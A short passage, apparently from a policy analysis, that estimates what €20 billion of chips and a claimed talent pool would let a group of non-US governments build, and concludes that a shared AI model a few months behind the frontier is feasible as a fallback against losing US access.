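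At an assumed price of \$40,000 per installed H100, €20 billion (roughly \$23 billion) would buy about 575,000, equal to a third of the computing power OpenAI used at the end of 2025. Newer chips provide more computing power for the money, but OpenAI's supply is also growing. The blueprint's estimate of talent is also generous. Its count of 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers who come from or work in countries other than the United States and China includes people who left for American laboratories.

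A competitive shared model is therefore possible but would take several years and much more money than these governments have committed. A model some months behind the leading models would be easier to build and would still give these governments a fallback if Washington cut off their access. They could also place it under any treaty they wanted others to join.
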